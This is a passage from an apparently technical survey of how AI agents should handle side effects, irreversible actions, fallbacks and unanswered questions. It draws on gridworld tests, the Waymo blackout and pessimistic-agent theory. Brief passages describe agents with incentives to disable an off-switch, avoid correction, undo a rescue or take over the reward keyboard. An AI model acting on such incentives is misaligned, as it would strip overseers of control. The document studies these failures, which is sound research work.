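- **Options:** the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck.
- **Damage:** a human is pacing across the path, and the agent must not bump into them.
- **Correction:** the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch, and the agent should leave the switch alone.
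- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and must not put the vase back afterwards.
- **Interference:** a pallet is moving towards a human, and the agent must not stop it.

The standard setup used 30 random auxiliary reward functions, though five were enough in Options. All the variants except the model-free one and the ordinary learner planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

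| Variant | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, compared with doing nothing at each step | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalising only decreases | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
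| AUP, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ordinary learner, no penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Every penalty passed Options and Damage, where the agent itself could cause the harm. Passing Offset and Interference depends on the comparison the penalty uses, because the world in those grids changes even if the agent does nothing.

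An agent that compares the world with its **starting state** treats any change as a side effect, whoever caused it. The moving pallet changes what the agent can achieve, so stopping it reduces the penalty. In the disk example, the agent would have a reason to stop the owner's colleague from deleting one of the colleague's own files at 02:00.

Comparing with **inaction**, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, removes this incentive, because the pallet would have moved anyway. But the vase would also have broken anyway, so the agent is penalized at every step while the vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Likewise, the disk agent would free the space for the job and then have a reason to make the job fail.

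The **stepwise inaction** comparison measures each action against doing nothing from that step on. Each effect counts once, when the agent causes it, and the agent has no reason to reverse a rescue. However, the agent must look ahead to notice delayed effects. The model-free variant compared only one step. Because the agent could still disable the off-switch at the next step, disabling it now made a difference of 1. If the comparison had been with actually being shut down, the difference would have been 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used.

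Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that looking ahead is not always enough. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it again. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. They recommend comparing with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

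An agent that uses this comparison fails Offset. In both cases the agent has changed what would have happened to a vase, but people want it to undo its effect on the door and leave the rescued vase alone. To tell the cases apart, the agent has to know which effects people want. It can't learn that from a comparison, and an agent that needs a fallback doesn't already know it.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, counting only tasks that would also have been possible if it had never acted. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, an agent with a simple reward for reversibility caused three side effects per run, as many as an agent with no penalty. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent had lost that reward anyway. The new method caused about one side effect per run when a neural network estimated the future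 tasks.

### Tests in larger environments

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned points for building or removing certain cells, and Turner measured side effects by how much it disturbed the green patterns. He used only one auxiliary reward function, from a small network trained on random exploration. The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm but only the task reward.

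| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of the ordinary agent's |

These results show that AUP can work without a perfect model or a hand-picked set of goals, though its benefit varied a lot between tasks. The measure compared the green patterns with how they would have developed without the agent, which assumes that people wanted them undisturbed. It remains unexplained why four or eight auxiliary functions worked worse than one, when more functions had helped in the small grids. When λ was too high, the agent stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during use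 to keep the rate of violations below a limit.

Turner also gives a theoretical reason for keeping options open. Suppose the agent doesn't know the true reward, but at each step there is a probability p that a human reveals it. Until then, the best policy is the one that maximises

R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V_R(s)]

with the discount reduced from γ to (1 − p)γ. The averages run over the possible reward functions, and V_R(s) is the most the agent could achieve from state s if R turned out to be the true one. An agent that only maximises its average score therefore has a reason to keep the folders if it expects an answer while they could still matter. As the expected time until the answer grows without limit, the second term stops mattering, and the agent is back to planning for the mean reward. Turner warns that keeping its own options open can also lead an agent to avoid correction.

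### Reversible in principle, costly in practice

Relative reachability can account for the time it takes to get back to a state, but not for the other resources required. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2018 paper, giving the example of a state that is one step away but takes a lot of resources to reach. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore sorts the actions of language-model agents into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that somebody can only compensate for at some cost, and those with no remedy. It argues that only better tools, not a better model or prompt, can make an action easier to undo, for example by adding a way to cancel an order.

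*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A complete record of the previous state must exist, the agent or person responsible must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the changed state. Archiving the folders meets the second condition only if the agent can retrieve them without waking the owner.

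Their experiments show that undoing an action can do harm. When the agent edited a file and somebody else changed it afterwards, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the two versions kept both when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. Deleting a database table the agent had created also deleted a row that had been added since, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

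People also disagree about which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can call. One of them then reviewed a sample of 148 ratings with AI assistance, agreed with 75, and moved 67 of the other 73 to a less reversible class. This is not a general error rate, because the reviewer was an author and the sample deliberately included the difficult classes.

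*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent act only if its action is reversible enough. People write rules in advance that list which tool undoes which, with a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse keeps the full score, a compensating action loses a fraction for drawbacks such as delay, and an irreversible action scores 0. A plan's score is that of its least reversible step, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. If the rules took 30% off archiving's score for the hours of waiting, archiving would score at most 0.70, so the system would block it along with deletion and the job would fail.

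Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service with six language models and three kinds of business. Average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks it rose for four of the six models, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on retail tasks it fell by 0.24 for one of the stronger models. Refusing to act by default can therefore lower task performance, but task reward doesn't directly measure how much harm the system prevented, so the test can't show whether the losses were worth it.

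### Stopping is also an action

Driverless cars have the most developed rules for what to do when a machine can't continue. SAE International, the engineering society whose standard J3016 sets out the levels of driving automation, calls the state the car should reach a minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition defines this as a stable, stopped condition that a person or the system can bring the car to, to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue.

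UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* applies this idea to cars that keep their lane by themselves while the driver does something else. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, and the car's displays must suspend whatever else the driver was using them for, as UNECE explains in an earlier version. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill in its lane, normally by no more than 4 metres per second every second, unless the driver takes over first.

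A car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises amendments that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and the minimal risk manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre shouldn't be called minimal risk if the car performs it without analysing its surroundings, and that simply stopping doesn't always reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A stop that was safe at first can become dangerous as traffic changes. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes operators who may have to choose between leaving a car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

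On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's permits that month. Cruise recalled its 950 cars in November, explaining that the software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact and so moved the car out of traffic. The recall changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision of this kind.

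Cruise had prepared two sensible routines. Pulling over protects people from a second crash, and staying still protects anyone trapped under the car. The car ran the wrong one because it had misjudged what had just happened, and a fallback is most likely to run when the agent already understands the situation poorly. SAE's definition mentions only the risk of a crash, so it doesn't help choose between the routines after a crash has happened.

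### A test for a default

A designer can ask three questions about any proposed default before the agent works alone. The table gives the answers for the disk agent and for a car.

| Default | Is it available in every state? | Can the agent leave it later? | Who bears its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the folders alone | Yes | Until the job fails at 06:00 | The owner, who loses the job |
| Archive the folders | Only if the archive has room | Yes, after some hours | The owner, if they need the folders in the morning |
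| Stop in the lane | Only if the car can brake safely | Only if moving off is safe | Passengers and other drivers |
| Pull over | Only if there is a clear space beside the road | Usually | Anyone in or near the path of the car |

Some defaults that seem usable may not be **available** when the agent needs them. Turner notes that some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing. If the default is to archive files, for example, the archive is most likely to be full on a night when the disk is full too. *Automated vehicles* suggests that a car should not drive in places where its minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the driving.

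**Being able to reverse the default later** matters because an answer may still arrive. If the agent archives folders at 01:00, it has time to restore them before the owner gets up, but at 05:55 it doesn't. Whether an action passes this test can therefore depend on when the agent takes it.

The harm from a default often falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the pedestrian under the Cruise car and the drivers stuck behind Waymo's stopped cars during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. A penalty for side effects can miss this harm completely, because it treats doing nothing as harmless.

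The disk agent can run all three checks while its owner is still awake. If the archive is too small for the old folders, the owner can decide in advance whether the agent should let the job fail or delete a folder.

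## Decide what to do while a question goes unanswered

Once a designer has chosen a default, the agent still has to decide when to stop waiting for an answer and use the default. The disk agent can message its owner at bedtime, and the reply may come in five minutes, at five in the morning or never. The agent could archive the folders immediately, archive them at the last minute or wait all night, and the scores for these plans differ a lot.

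### A question that may get no reply

Asking a question is an action like any other, except that the answer arrives after a delay or not at all. The agent has a deadline, after which an answer can't change what it does. Let q be the probability that an answer arrives before the deadline.

Once the agent has a reply, it takes the best action for the row of the table that applies. It deletes the folders if they are clutter (10), leaves them alone if the owner needs them in the morning (−4), and archives them if they are the only copy (7). The average, weighted by probability, is 0.90 × 10 + 0.08 × (−4) + 0.02 × 7 = 8.82.

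Two possible losses affect when the agent should act. If it archives the folders before a reply comes, it has to correct its work afterward. Suppose the correction loses 0.4 points if the folders are clutter and 1.75 if the agent has to bring them back. The expected loss k is then 0.90 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 1.75 = 0.5. Putting off the work may also cause a loss d, for instance because a full disk slows the computer all night. The table leaves out d and compares four plans when a reply is fairly likely and when it is unlikely.

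| Plan | Average score | q = 0.5 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Archive now, correct it if a reply comes | (1 − q) × 5.96 + q × (8.82 − k) | 7.14 | 6.08 |
| Wait, archive at the last safe moment | (1 − q) × 5.96 + q × 8.82 − d | 7.39 | 6.10 |
| Wait, then do nothing | (1 − q) × (−4) + q × 8.82 − d | 2.41 | −3.36 |

Subtracting the second formula from the third gives qk − d, so waiting and then archiving beats archiving now when qk exceeds d. Here, that means the penalty for delay must be less than 0.25 points. If corrections carried no penalty, the agent would have no reason to wait.

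Waiting for a reply with no plan for what to do if none comes does far worse than either. At q = 0.5 it scores about five points lower than archiving at the last moment, and the whole difference comes from the nights when nobody replies.

The default also affects how hard the agent should try to get an answer. Suppose a phone call would raise the chance of a reply from 50% to 90%. If the agent's default is to archive, the call is worth 0.4 × (8.82 − 5.96) = 1.14 points. If its default is to do nothing, the call is worth 0.4 × (8.82 + 4) = 5.13 points, so the agent has much more reason to wake its owner at night.

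### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the classic account of irreversible decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They consider a planner who can develop a piece of land or preserve it, and who will later know more about the benefits of each. The planner can still develop preserved land, but can't restore developed land. Arrow and Fisher show that even a planner who cares only about average results should develop less than they would based on the averages alone, because developing now gives up the chance to use the later information. They call the value of that chance quasi-option value. In their account, irreversibility lowers the benefit of an action, which the planner still weighs against its cost, so it isn't by itself a reason to refuse.

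In the disk example, deleting scores 6.2 whether or not the owner replies, because no reply can bring the folders back. Archiving scores 5.96 + q × (8.82 − 5.96 − k), which is 7.14 when q and k are both 0.5. An agent that only maximises its average score therefore archives the folders, whereas it deleted them when it expected no reply. Turner's formula gives an agent a similar reason to keep its options open when a human may reveal its goal later.

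Archiving beats deleting even when a reply is unlikely, as long as its probability q is above 0.24 / 2.36, or about 10%. Below that, the averaging agent deletes. Option value therefore protects the folders only while the agent believes somebody may answer, and the agent still needs the cautious planning rules for nights when nobody will.

### When the last safe moment is uncertain

The calculation so far assumes that the agent knows exactly how late it can start archiving. In practice a copy may take longer than usual, and a late archive is no better than doing nothing, because the job fails. Let m be the probability that the archive misses the deadline when the agent starts at what it believes to be the last safe moment. On nights without a reply, waiting now scores 5.96 − 9.96m. Waiting beats archiving at once only when

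qk > d + (1 − q) × 9.96 × m

With q and k at 0.5 and no penalty for delay itself, m has to be below about 5%, because archiving too early loses at most half a point on average, while missing the deadline loses about ten.

The agent can also start at a time in between. In the next table, the chance of a reply before the deadline is still 50%, but it is spread over the night. The figures for replies and late archives are invented.

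| Start archiving at | Chance that a reply has already come | Chance that the archive is late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime | 0% | 0% | 7.14 |
| 01:00 | 20% | 0% | 7.24 |
| 03:00 | 30% | 2% | 7.19 |
| 04:00 | 32% | 10% | 6.80 |
| 05:00 | 40% | 50% | 4.85 |

The best of these times is 01:00, when the archive is still certain to finish. Waiting until 03:00 gives the owner more time to reply, but the 2% risk of a failed job outweighs that benefit.

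The agent can do better by splitting the work. Archiving consists of copying the folders, which takes hours, and removing the originals, which takes seconds. If the agent copies the folders at bedtime and waits until 05:50 to remove the originals, it can change course for nearly the whole night without the slow copying putting the deadline at risk. Its score is then close to 7.39, less the deduction for copying. If the owner replies at 05:30 that they need the folders in the morning, the agent has only made an unnecessary copy.

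### How assistance games produce this behaviour

The agent doesn't need a special rule for splitting its work this way. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. Researchers now call this an assistance game. The goal is a hidden part of the problem, and the robot learns about it from what the human does.

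If the human's way of behaving is fixed, the robot faces a partially observable Markov decision process, an ordinary planning problem in which the agent can't see part of the state. Here it can't see the goal θ. The robot keeps a posterior b over the possible goals, and the value of being in state s is

V(s, b) = max over a of (E_b[R(s, a; θ)] + γ E[V(s′, b′)])

where a is the robot's action, s′ is the next state, γ discounts later rewards, and b′ is the posterior after the robot has seen the human's next action. The last term contains the option value. An action that keeps several goals within reach leads to states s′ where the agent can make good use of whatever b′ turns out to be. If no news can arrive, b′ always equals b, and the agent is back to planning for the mean reward.

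In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues describe a robot that has to bake a pie for a person who is too busy to answer questions. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. It makes the dough, which every pie needs, and leaves the filling until it can ask. If she would get very hungry before it could find out, it guesses. A robot that first learns a reward and then plans with it has no reason to delay the filling, because it treats the reward as settled while it acts.

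The pie problem has only three fillings, and larger problems are too hard to solve exactly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents an approximate method that works in a much larger game, where an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. Each correct block earns both players a point, and each wrong one loses a point. Some of the work, such as digging the foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan, while the final decorations depend on its details.

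Their method trains a neural network to predict the reward and the human's next action, then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. They tested it with a simulated human on 1,000 games, in houses the assistant had not seen in training.

| Who builds | Share of the house completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
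| Simulated human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With the best version of a standard learning method | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a separate study with real players, people also needed fewer actions when the assistant helped, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When a player outlined a foundation, the assistant dug it out. When the assistant had built walls one block too tall and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

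This is good evidence that an agent can plan at a useful scale when the goal is hidden from it, but weaker evidence about an agent working alone. The player was building throughout, so nearly every move revealed something about the plan, and the assistant could remove a misplaced block. The method also depends on a model of how people behave, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could do badly with real people.

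For an agent with an unanswered question, the hardest part of that model is interpreting silence. Suppose the owner has seen the message and would reply half the time if the folders were clutter, but nine times in ten if they mattered. Silence would then raise the probability of clutter from 90% to 97.8%, and the average score for deleting would rise to 9.17, against 6.77 for archiving. But if the owner is asleep, silence is equally likely in every case, so the probabilities should not change. An agent that wrongly assumes its owner is awake will treat the silence as evidence for deleting.

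### Timeouts with a stated default

A simple way to keep silence from counting as an answer is to decide in advance what will happen if no one replies. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for the messages that people and agents exchange while they work together. One optional part, called "whisper", covers short questions in the middle of a task. Each question comes with a fixed set of possible answers, a deadline, and a default that takes effect if the deadline passes without an answer. In one example, a customer with two open orders asks to cancel one without making clear which, and the support agent asks a colleague which to cancel.

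The protocol records a timeout separately from an abstention, in which a person or agent deliberately declines to decide. Otherwise, someone reading the log later couldn't tell whether a colleague had looked at the question and refused or had been away.

CHAP is a draft, and Shahid and colleagues list trials in real workplaces as future work. A stated default also isn't necessarily safe. The format allows "delete the folders if I hear nothing by 05:50" as well as "archive them". The operator has to choose a default that the person could accept even if they never saw the question.

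For the disk, the agent could ask whether to delete the folders, archive them or leave them alone, and add that it will archive them at 05:50 if it gets no reply. It should also mention that restoring archived files takes some hours. An owner who sees the message at midnight can then decide whether to reply or accept the default.

The question is still useful after its deadline. CHAP has a format for handing work from one person to the next, which includes a summary of the task, its current status, the next action, whatever is blocking progress, and the rules in force. An owner who comes down to breakfast needs much the same from the agent:

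- what it found and which readings of the instruction it couldn't choose between;
- what it did at the deadline, and that it did so because nobody had replied;
- where the folders are now, how to get them back and how long that takes;
- what it has left undecided.

The last item is easy to overlook because archiving solved the shortage of space at 06:00 but didn't settle whether the owner wants the folders. If the agent marks the question as closed, a later clean-up may delete the archived copy as unwanted.

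### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a large fleet of machines sent people questions faster than they could answer them. A substation fire had cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive reports that, according to the utility, PG&E, the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area.

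Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that the car waits until somebody answers, which usually happens promptly.

This worked for several hours. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car that was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. He sent her five messages in three hours, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's account in Mass Transit (2026). Waymo had been returning some cars to the depot since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts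 at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended service and increased its efforts to park the cars or call them back. Service resumed in most of the city the next day.

Three days after the outage, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day it happened. It attributed the delays to a backlog created by a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars on the road.

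The size of the disruption is harder to establish. At a conference with the regulator in January, a Waymo representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo's filing later that month disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, or nearly two for each car. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, workers had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

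CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. That is also the largest number of retrievals consistent with Waymo's percentage, so the two figures may include some of the same cars.

Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. In a filing for itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, counted three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing* reports that city dispatchers trying to report stalled cars called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

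Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also mentions the loss of cellular service. In its filing, Waymo attributes the problem to slow responses to a surge in requests. Most of the stopped cars eventually continued without anybody fetching them, which fits a backlog better than a complete loss of contact, though it doesn't rule out gaps in coverage. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises the possibility that the remote workers could reach the cars but the cars rejected their recommendations.

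### Why unfamiliar situations overload the people who answer

It makes sense for a single car to request help at a dark traffic signal. But an outage raises the same question for every car nearby, so they all request help within a short time. Waymo told the city that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for its whole fleet, which then had more than 2,500 cars.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose 40 workers are free to help cars in a blackout, each answer takes one minute, and a car drives for five minutes between questions. With 100 cars in the area, about 17 questions arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. The workers can give 40 answers a minute, which is enough for up to 240 cars. With 800 cars, each car gets an answer only once every 800 / 40 = 20 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for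 the other 15, so about 600 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment.

Doubling the number of workers would cut the 15-minute wait to five minutes. Having each car ask half as many questions, one after every ten minutes of driving, would cut it only to ten. Using one answer for all the cars would help more, since they are all asking nearly the same question.

Waymo's staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send to remote workers. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. The cars will cross more dark signals without a human check, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the remote workers used to tell a car not to go. If they nearly always agreed with the car, the confirmations caused congestion and prevented little harm.

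The order in which workers answer requests matters too. Smith suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this can make delays grow faster than the shortage of staff would explain. In images from the blackout, some Waymo cars were blocking others, so workers may have needed to free particular cars first. The option-value calculation supports answering some requests first, because waiting does less harm when a car is parked at the kerb than when it is in the middle of an intersection, holding up other people.

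Smith also argues that a car should count as Level 4, which needs no human to take over, only if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for an answer. If it pauses in a lane of traffic, he would classify it as Level 3, which requires a human ready to step in. A time limit would help. A car that pulled over after two minutes without an answer would do much less harm during a 15-minute backlog, provided it had somewhere to pull over.

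The same overload could reach the disk agent. Suppose a software update leaves unfamiliar folders on thousands of computers at one company, each looked after by an agent, and all the agents message the same support desk on the same night. Based on ordinary nights, each agent may have estimated a 50% chance of a reply, but the true chance tonight is 5%. An agent that waits and then does nothing scores −3.36 on average, while one that waits and then archives scores 6.10. An agent that maximises its average score and realises the desk is overloaded therefore deletes the folders, which scores 6.2. To prevent this, a designer has to forbid deletion without a reply or use a rule that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

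### Critics and officials after the blackout

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argue in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show they can handle large-scale failures. Cummings also wants federal rules on remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. Koopman worries about an earthquake, when roads must be clear and many cars may again need help at once.

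William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, took the opposite view. He told the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without the extra human confirmation. His argument is strongest for dark signals, which Waymo's cars could already handle, and weaker for situations nobody has prepared them for.

In 2026, California's two regulators looked into the incident, and the Department of Motor Vehicles was already working on standards for remote drivers. On 2 March, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo's managers. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) quotes Supervisor Bilal Mahmood as saying that stalled cars had hindered emergency vehicles on their way to the burning substation. At the hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper took responsibility for the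 city's difficulty in reaching the company and said it now kept a line open for large events.

Waymo's cars were involved in more gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations. Afterwards, Lurie asked the state's transportation secretary for tighter rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency workers.

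In November, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Several Waymo cars couldn't get through and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Marking a region as blacked out helps a car at a dark traffic light, but not one facing standing water.

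## Know what can be guaranteed with little help or none

Waymo revised its procedures after the blackout, but a designer can't rely on learning from mistakes when a single one would be permanent. The designer needs some assurance before the agent works alone. Several theorems show that an agent can ask a mentor (a human or trusted policy that can choose actions for it) less and less often and still do about as well as the mentor. Nearly all of them assume that the mentor always answers, so a designer has to check what each theorem still guarantees when the mentor is unavailable.

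### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent for situations where the designer can't list everything that might go wrong. The agent considers a large set of world-models. Each one predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after any sequence of actions, so a world-model includes a reward hypothesis as well as a view of the facts. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step the agent does the following:

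1. It updates the probability of every world-model, using Bayes' rule.
2. It takes world-models in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share β.
3. It finds the policy with the best worst case among the world-models it has kept.
4. It either follows that policy or defers to the mentor, who then picks the action.

The three readings in the disk example can be treated as three world-models. If β is below 0.90, the agent keeps only the "clutter" reading and deletes the folders. If β is 0.90 or more, it also keeps the "needed in the morning" reading and does nothing, as it would if it planned for the worst case across all three.

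To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model at random from its posterior, along with a mentor-model, which is a hypothesis about how the mentor behaves. Let X be the value the mentor would achieve if both draws were right, and Y the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy. The agent defers if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount Z. It also defers whenever Y is zero, which Cohen and Hutter call the "zero condition".

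Rescaling the disk scores so that −60 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1 puts rewards between 0 and 1. Doing nothing then scores 0.80, so Y is 0.80 for the more cautious agent. If it draws "clutter" (90% likely) and a mentor who would delete the folders (also 90%), X is 1. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent then defers one time in ten. Its overall chance of asking is about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8%, since the other draws add almost nothing. This is low for an agent that might destroy somebody's only copy, but the questions are meant to let it learn from a mentor who may do better than its cautious plan. Worst-case planning and the zero condition protect against disaster.

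### What the pessimistic agent guarantees

In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, with probability 1. The proof assumes that the agent's world-models include the true world and its mentor-models include the mentor's real policy, each with some prior probability, and that the agent's actual rewards stay above some small positive amount. As long as the mentor seems able to do better, the agent keeps some chance of deferring, and each time it defers it learns more about where the mentor's choices lead. Its leading world-models eventually make the same predictions about those results, so the worst-case value of behaving like the mentor rises to its true value. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case, so it eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

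The probability of asking falls to zero for the same reason, because X eventually stops exceeding Y by any real margin. The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of one half, and the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. But these results describe only what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity. Cohen and Hutter don't say how many steps the agent needs, and they know of no such bounds on performance for environments this general.

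Their safety result covers the agent's whole life. Take any event E that has never happened, such as the deletion of somebody's only copy. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor chose the action, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. To see where c comes from, imagine a twin of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and pays a reward of 0 forever after. The constant c is the twin's prior probability divided by w. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin stays c times as probable as the true model. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the twin, and any policy about to cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks a policy with a positive worst case if there is one. Otherwise Y is zero and the mentor chooses.

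The designer never has to think of E, but the set of world-models has to contain the twin. Cohen and Hutter include every world-model that a computer could run within some limit on time and memory. This works only if a check for E also fits within that limit. β may also have to be extremely close to 1. If the true world-model has a prior of one in a thousand, and its twin is a thousand times less probable, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control would help, because the agent would then start work alone with a much higher probability on the true model.

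The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would also avoid using a better compression tool for the first time. Nobody can run this agent with more than a very simple set of world-models, because calculating the posterior takes too much computation. Cohen and Hutter hope it will inspire approximations that people can run.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss an agent that is unsure whether its reward is the number an operator types on a keyboard or the operators' satisfaction, which the number is supposed to express. An agent that maximises its average reward might gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which reading is right. The pessimistic agent values this plan no higher than its low value under the second reading, as long as it still considers both readings possible. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and don't claim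 to have settled the matter.

### Measuring safety as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid Bayesian world-models in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* because they are hard to compute with. In each round, their agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all the rounds. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

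Small risks build up quickly over many decisions. Suppose each decision the agent makes without help carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and the mentor's decisions carry none. After 1,000 unaided decisions, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63%.

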